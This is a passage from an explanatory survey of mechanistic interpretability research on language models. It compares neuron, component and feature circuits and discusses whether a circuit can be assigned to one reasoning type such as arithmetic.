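Both Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks share few of their important neurons. Their results still seem to conflict, because Han and colleagues found that formal, physical and social tasks rely on largely separate groups of neurons, while Li and Subramani found circuits that were barely consistent even within one task. The studies differ in whether they could detect neurons shared by related tasks. Han and colleagues had 8 to 20 tasks in each domain. Li and Subramani had one closely related pair, the two sets of science questions, whose neuron circuits overlapped far more (0.35 to 0.56) than those of any other pair (at most 0.19).

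The corrupted prompts also limit what Li and Subramani's tasks can show about knowledge. In all three multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompt lists the same options in a different order, so only the letter of the right answer changes. This favours parts that locate the right option and produce its letter over parts that hold the scientific knowledge. Choosing a colour from the prompt requires no science, yet with RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the science questions had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86.

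Averaging over examples can make a circuit look more stable than it is. Suppose that neuron A has a score of 1 on every example, and neuron B has a score of 50 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest:

Average score of A: 1

Average score of B: 0.1 × 50 = 5

Ranking by average score puts B well ahead of A. Li and Subramani's rule drops B because it appears in too few examples, and keeps A if a score of 1 is high enough for the top 10%. Studies that give each neuron a single score per task can therefore find circuits that include neurons that matter a lot on a few examples and not at all on most.

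In both studies, a looser cut-off made the results less specific. When Li and Subramani kept 30% of neurons per example instead of 10%, the gap for their EAP-IG neuron circuits fell from 29.4 points to 18.1. The domains Han and colleagues found also became less distinct. A study with a strict cut-off will therefore tend to find clearer modules.

The models also differ in size. The largest in Li and Subramani's study has 4 billion parameters, and the smallest in the other study has 24 billion. Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct from those of other tasks.

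The results also depend on whether circuits are compared by their components or by the connections between them. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues compared used all the same MLP blocks but differed in most of their connections.

### The case for features

If whole components are too coarse and neurons too variable, features might be a better unit. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a large dictionary of directions. It first computes how active each feature is:

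f = g( W(x − b) + c )

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of feature activations, g is a function that sets low values to zero, and W, b and c are learned. The autoencoder then approximates x by multiplying the direction of each active feature by its activation and adding the results. According to Anthropic's researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a penalty during training ensures that only a very small fraction of the features are active for any given input.

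Researchers turned to feature dictionaries because neurons looked uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls two supporting results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If a typical neuron has several unrelated uses, a neuron circuit for sums will include neurons that also do other things, and features ought to separate those uses.

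Li and Subramani tested whether this produces better circuits in Gemma 2 2B, which has a public set of sparse autoencoders. The table shows the EAP-IG results, with the specificity gap expressed as a percentage of the model's original accuracy.

| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (%) | 91–100 on every task | 9.4 on average | 17.3 on average |
| Specificity gap (%) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
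| Parts in the average circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Circuits made of features were a tenth of the size of circuits made of neurons and about as specific, which makes them easier to inspect. Features were also somewhat more consistent than neurons, but most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency.

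The two methods aren't entirely comparable. The autoencoders read the residual stream, which includes everything the attention heads have copied, whereas neuron circuits cover only the MLP blocks. The autoencoders also left 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part fixed when they removed features, so any task information in it remained after the ablation.

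### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues challenged the belief that a circuit has to be made of features to be small. They used a grammar benchmark in which the model chooses the verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. For a circuit to count as good, the model had to keep preferring the right verb when they ablated everything else, and lose that preference when they ablated the circuit.

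Earlier comparisons often treated each number in an MLP block's output vector as a neuron, as Stolfo and colleagues did in GPT-J. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units and needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size. They attribute this difference to the block's nonlinear function, which acts on each hidden unit separately and so encourages the model's computations to align with these units. No such function acts on the individual numbers in the output.

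With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's output by altering those neurons.

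A circuit of 200 neurons that works on new sentences is far more consistent than anything Li and Subramani found at the neuron level, probably mainly because the tasks differ. Choosing between a singular and a plural verb always depends on the same distinction, whereas the numbers change from sum to sum and the subject changes from one science question to the next. Circuit size also matters, since even the top 1% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 2,400 neurons, and most of those may contribute little.

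Arora and colleagues also point out that neurons, unlike features, need no extra training and leave no uninterpretable error terms in a circuit.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Small circuits are less useful if nobody can tell what their neurons do. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with a different function for each sign can therefore count as two poles with one function each. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

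*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

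AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because passages that activate a neuron for Colorado are easier to tell from random text than from passages about Utah. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

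Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This weakens another argument for learned features, that each layer represents concepts in its own way, and makes it more reasonable to compare neurons from different layers by the words they promote.

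Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such results: superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors expects a model to use superposition mainly in the residual stream, which needs more compression. The dimensions of Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this, since its residual stream has 2,304 numbers at each position to carry the outputs of 239,616 neurons.

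*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that the neurons are so clean. It repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 models and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In every family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

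| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. According to inneratom-ai, including that expert raises the share to about 18% of their model's active neurons, or 12% with a better choice of which neurons to keep. These results concern how many neurons a model needs; inneratom-ai plans to test separately whether each neuron has only one function.

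The counts are also far above the 200 neurons in the grammar circuits, because the two tests differ. A grammar circuit only has to preserve the difference between two verbs, with everything else held at its average. The neurons in the table have to keep predictions for ordinary text almost unchanged with all other neurons set to zero. A model can therefore have a small circuit for one contrast and still use hundreds of thousands of neurons on each word.

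Even if each neuron had only one function, circuits would still vary between examples. If one neuron promotes "Paris" and another promotes "Rome", the circuits for the two capitals will differ.

### Using neurons and features for control

Researchers can also compare units more practically, by how well each works for detecting and changing behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as using directions trained for the purpose.

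However, success at steering is weak evidence that a direction stands for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model on four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied, and two vectors that each steer well on one task but whose sum steers on an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to do this, so features and neurons that arise in ordinary training may behave more simply. The objection still applies to both, because a neuron's output vector is also a direction, and a test at one strength may not predict its effect at another.

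## Can a circuit be assigned to one reasoning type?

Suppose researchers run activation patching on prompts such as "27 + 35 =", find a circuit, and call it the model's arithmetic circuit. The experiment shows only that certain parts of the model affect its answers to these prompts. By using that name, the researchers also assume four things, any of which can be wrong: that the circuit does the calculating, that other kinds of question depend on it less, that no other circuit would fit the results as well, and that "arithmetic" matches a real division inside the model.

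### What the corrupted prompt isolates

Activation patching traces the difference between two prompts, so the corrupted prompt determines which process it finds. Take this word problem, whose answer is 6:

"Ben had 9 stamps and Mia had 7. Each of them sold 3. The number of stamps Ben has now is"

Changing one word at a time gives three corrupted prompts:

| Change | New answer | Process that patching can isolate |
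|---|---|---|
| "3" to "4" | 5 | Bringing the amount sold into the calculation |
| "sold" to "bought" | 12 | Choosing between subtraction and addition |
| "Ben" to "Mia" in the last sentence | 4 | Finding the right person's stamps |

All three circuits would include the late parts that produce the result, because the result changes each time, but their earlier parts would differ. With the change of name, patching would mostly find heads that track people, a task closer to identifying indirect objects than to arithmetic. Renaming Ben as Tom throughout would leave the answer at 6, so there would be no second answer to compare with the first.

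Cheng and colleagues saw such a difference in Llama 3 8B, where changing the verb pointed to earlier layers than changing the numbers did. Wong and colleagues write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another example, this time for facts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that represent the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

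Patching also misses any part that does the same thing on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair reveals the parts that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country. For the same reason, the usual pairs of sums miss any part that detects that a prompt is a sum, although such a part might fit the label "arithmetic" better than any other. To find it, researchers would have to compare a sum with a prompt that isn't a sum, and the two would differ in many other ways too.

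### General damage and double dissociation

Removing the circuit found on sums may make the model worse at sums, but this says little without results for other tasks. In the following invented example, the numbers are drops in accuracy in percentage points:

| General damage | Sums | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit found on sums | 40 | 37 |
| Remove the circuit found on facts | 36 | 39 |

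Either circuit could consist of parts that the model needs for every task. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct made the model answer "What is the capital of France?" with garbled characters. The model had lost its ability to produce language at all, but someone who tested it only on capital cities might have concluded that the three neurons store facts.

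The next table, also invented, shows a double dissociation:

| Double dissociation | Sums | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit found on sums | 40 | 3 |
| Remove the circuit found on facts | 4 | 38 |

The term comes from studies of brain damage in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another, while a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Hanna and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard to get for human brains because it depends on natural experiments or coarse stimulation. In a language model, researchers can remove any part they choose.

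Both rows are necessary because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 1 logit on every sum and by 5 logits on every fact. Damage that reduces every lead by 2 logits would make the model fail all the sums and none of the facts. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that the damage had hit a specialised arithmetic circuit. The second row would correct this mistake, because such general damage can't harm the facts more than the sums.

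The size of an accuracy drop also depends on baseline accuracy. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If a model is reduced to guessing on two such tasks, its accuracy falls by 70 points on a task where it started at 95%, but by only 10 points on one where it started at 35%. Researchers can avoid this problem by matching the tasks' baseline accuracy or by reporting the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses.

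The ablations by Han and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. Average accuracy before ablation was similar in all four domains, from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for language, and each domain's neurons mattered more for its own tasks than for others. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that correct answers led by similar margins in logits. The comparison of recall and reasoning by Fartale and colleagues also had the form of a double dissociation, but it used only 30 questions of each kind.

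Even a clean double dissociation does not show what distinguishes the two circuits. The answer to a sum is usually a number and the answer to a factual question is often a name, so one circuit might contain parts that produce numbers and the other parts that produce names.

Comparing a circuit with random neurons does not solve these problems. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B using two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect also held on new capital questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every country, so there is no evidence that the neurons distinguish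 Paris from Stockholm.

The neurons might still represent something common to all capital questions, or they might only support the two-option format. Replacing their activations with those recorded on sums in the same format would help distinguish these possibilities. If the neurons represent the kind of question, their activations should differ between capitals and sums, and the replacement should affect the answer.

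### What shared parts can mean

The circuits for two tasks may share parts because the tasks use a common algorithm, because the model needs those parts for many unrelated tasks, or because the same part does two unrelated jobs, as a polysemantic neuron does. An overlap score cannot show which explanation is correct.

The best-known case of tasks sharing circuit components comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model has to give the name that appears only once. In Colored Objects, the model reads a description of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them, such as the pencil.

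The researchers used path patching, which measures a head's effect along one route through the model. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover heads" in later layers copy the answer. The repetition guides the copying differently in each task. In the names task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in the colours task, "content gatherer heads" bring in information about which object the question concerns.

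Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, were only in the name circuit, and three content gatherer heads were only in the colour circuit. These figures cover only attention heads because the researchers did not patch the MLP blocks.

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were not doing the same job for colours as they do for names. They forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new errors. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

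That response is better evidence for a common algorithm than the 78% overlap, because it shows that the shared heads interact in the same way on both tasks. The gain in accuracy is less informative because the intervention used information about which colours were wrong. Changing only the negative mover, which directly lowers the logits of those colours, already raised accuracy to 78.1%.

Two further tasks suggest that some of the shared heads copy information for many purposes. When GPT-2 Medium named a country's capital, it used seven mover heads, four of which it also used for names and colours, even though recalling a capital is a different task from finding a name in the prompt. The rest of the capital circuit was mostly MLP blocks, and only 4 of the circuit's 16 parts belonged to both the name and colour circuits. The circuit for choosing a later year shared 3 of its 18 parts with the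 name circuit and 4 with the colour circuit.

Low overlap can also be misleading. In GPT-2 Large, the name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they shared none, yet several of the top heads from the name task were also mover heads on the colour task. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, and the two tasks may rely on different ones.

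Li and Subramani object that studies of reuse have treated shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those parts. They also suggest that infrastructure may be worth studying for its own sake, since reusable operations could help a model handle new situations. Shared heads are also harder to interpret when the tasks have the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and warns that the heads they share might combine evidence or might only help to produce the answer.

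Researchers can test what a part shared by two tasks does by copying its activation from one task into the other. If a head represents "the second item in the list" on both tasks, copying its activation from a question about names into one about colours should make the model choose the second colour. If the head has two unrelated uses, the copied activation should have no such systematic effect.

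### Several circuits for one behaviour

Calling something "the" arithmetic circuit also assumes that there is only one. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable in the sense that the usual tests leave only one explanation of a behaviour.

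They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even this simple function has more than one algorithm:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. They also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

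Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training networks on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. A language model learns many tasks, which might leave fewer explanations for each, although the experiments give little sign that the number would fall to one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They also discuss two ways to respond to it. One is to accept any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit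 different things but give the same predictions. The other is to adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in pre-trained language models. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each was 100% accurate with all other edges set to zero. As they repeated the search to find 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all the circuits kept shrinking.

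Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid way to perform the task, and that researchers should stop treating it as the only one. They distinguish this from self-repair because they think several circuits coexist in the intact model. But their search looks for sets of edges that can do the task alone, and the intact model may not rely on those sets. Removing one circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained, so the two circuits are not simply backups for each other.

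Yavuz tested uniqueness on a smaller scale, with questions that combine two facts. For one question about *The Lion King*, the model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, copying four of them was enough to change the answer.

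Across three models, the full group of 12 neurons changed the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of the other 13. Confident answers may therefore depend on a more specific set of neurons, although Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results.

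Researchers can also find different circuits for the same task when they make different but reasonable choices of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, on the task of identifying indirect objects in the smallest GPT-2. Fewer than half produced a usable circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%. Early layers were the most important in 48% of the circuits, and late layers in 44%.

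Circuits that look different may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, found with common or rare tokens in five models. The circuits differed, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and to recall an answer from a memorised table after another. The same tests detected two mechanisms in these transformers, so they can distinguish copying from recall when the two are separate.

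Mahale rejects this explanation for the GPT-2 circuits because they did not behave alike. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the copying study mainly changed the input tokens, while Mahale changed the method. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and many of these circuits may be too small to perform the task.

To support a claim about reasoning types, researchers need to know how much circuits vary within a single task. If two searches on sums find circuits with an overlap of 0.04, the same overlap between a circuit for sums and a circuit for facts is no evidence that the model handles the two differently.

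### When the labels do not fit

A single question can involve more than one type of reasoning. A model may recall part of the answer to a sum, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with the last digit of 36 + 59. To decide whether a puddle is more likely to freeze in Oslo or Cairo in January, a model needs facts about the two cities' climates and an inference about water. A circuit found for this question could reflect either step or both, even if the question is labelled "commonsense".

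The model may also group tasks differently from these labels. When Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire removed little-used directions from a model's weights, its arithmetic and recall of memorised facts got worse, while its logical reasoning and use of facts stated in the prompt largely survived. They place these tasks on a continuum between reciting memorised text and general reasoning. For example, the model can use a memorised fact, such as the capital of France, in many different sentences, and it may solve a new sum using memorised rules.

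On this evidence, arithmetic belongs with factual recall rather than with logic. Han and colleagues classed both arithmetic and logic as formal reasoning, and found that formal reasoning tasks shared many neurons. Both results can be true, because the first study removed directions in the weights, while Han and colleagues compared the neurons that support an answer at the last token. But neither result shows that its grouping is the only one in the model. Arithmetic also divides further, since some neurons matter for only one or two operations.

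The model may not follow the steps that people would expect either. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times before it answers, using word problems such as 30 + 30 − 13. A person would probably work out 60 first. When the researchers replaced the part of Ouro's activations that corresponded to the answer, it wrote the digit they expected in 90% of cases. When they replaced the part that corresponded to the intermediate sum, it wrote the expected digit in only 1.7%. Ouro might represent the sum in a form that this test missed, but the result is not evidence that it adds first and subtracts afterwards.

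### Labels that hold by degree

A label such as "physical reasoning" describes something real about the model if researchers can use it to predict which tasks will suffer when they remove certain neurons, even if some of those neurons have other uses. The results from Han and colleagues are the best evidence for this view. Changing one task's top neurons harmed other tasks in the same domain about ten times as much, on average, as tasks in other domains, so someone who knew only each task's domain could have predicted much of the damage.

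This defence also makes the problem of multiple circuits less serious. The prediction is only that removing these neurons causes this damage, which can be true even if other neurons could also have served as a circuit. The defence fits the pragmatic answer that Méloux and colleagues discuss, which judges explanations by how well they predict and control behaviour.

But the defence holds only where the predictions succeed, and they were much weaker for social reasoning than for formal reasoning. Using circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani could predict almost nothing about the damage from a task's label, except for addition. The defence also depends on which label is used. The evidence from Han and colleagues supports the broad label "formal reasoning" but does not address factual recall.

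### Tests for a claim about a type

A claim that a circuit belongs to arithmetic, or to any other type, would need support from several tests:

1. Vary the contrast. Researchers should find the circuit with several kinds of corrupted prompt, including one that changes only irrelevant details. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for finding what each part does, and a wide range of prompts for confirming the whole circuit.
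2. Separate the type from the form of the answer. The table below crosses the two. An arithmetic circuit should matter for both questions in the first row, whereas a circuit for writing numbers would matter for both in the first column.
3. Look for a double dissociation between tasks of matched difficulty and baseline accuracy. A further test on ordinary text would reveal general damage.
4. Test the shared parts by copying their activations between tasks.
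5. Repeat the search with other methods and examples. The circuits for two types should differ more than repeated circuits for one type do, both in their parts and in what they can do.
6. Predict the damage to new tasks before running the ablation. If a circuit found on written sums is an arithmetic circuit, removing it should also harm questions about change from a banknote or the time a train arrives, and leave equally hard questions about history mostly intact.

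| | Answer is a number | Answer is a word |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 + 3 (8) | Is 5 + 3 odd or even? (even) |
| Factual recall | How many legs does a spider have? (8) | What is the capital of France? (Paris) |
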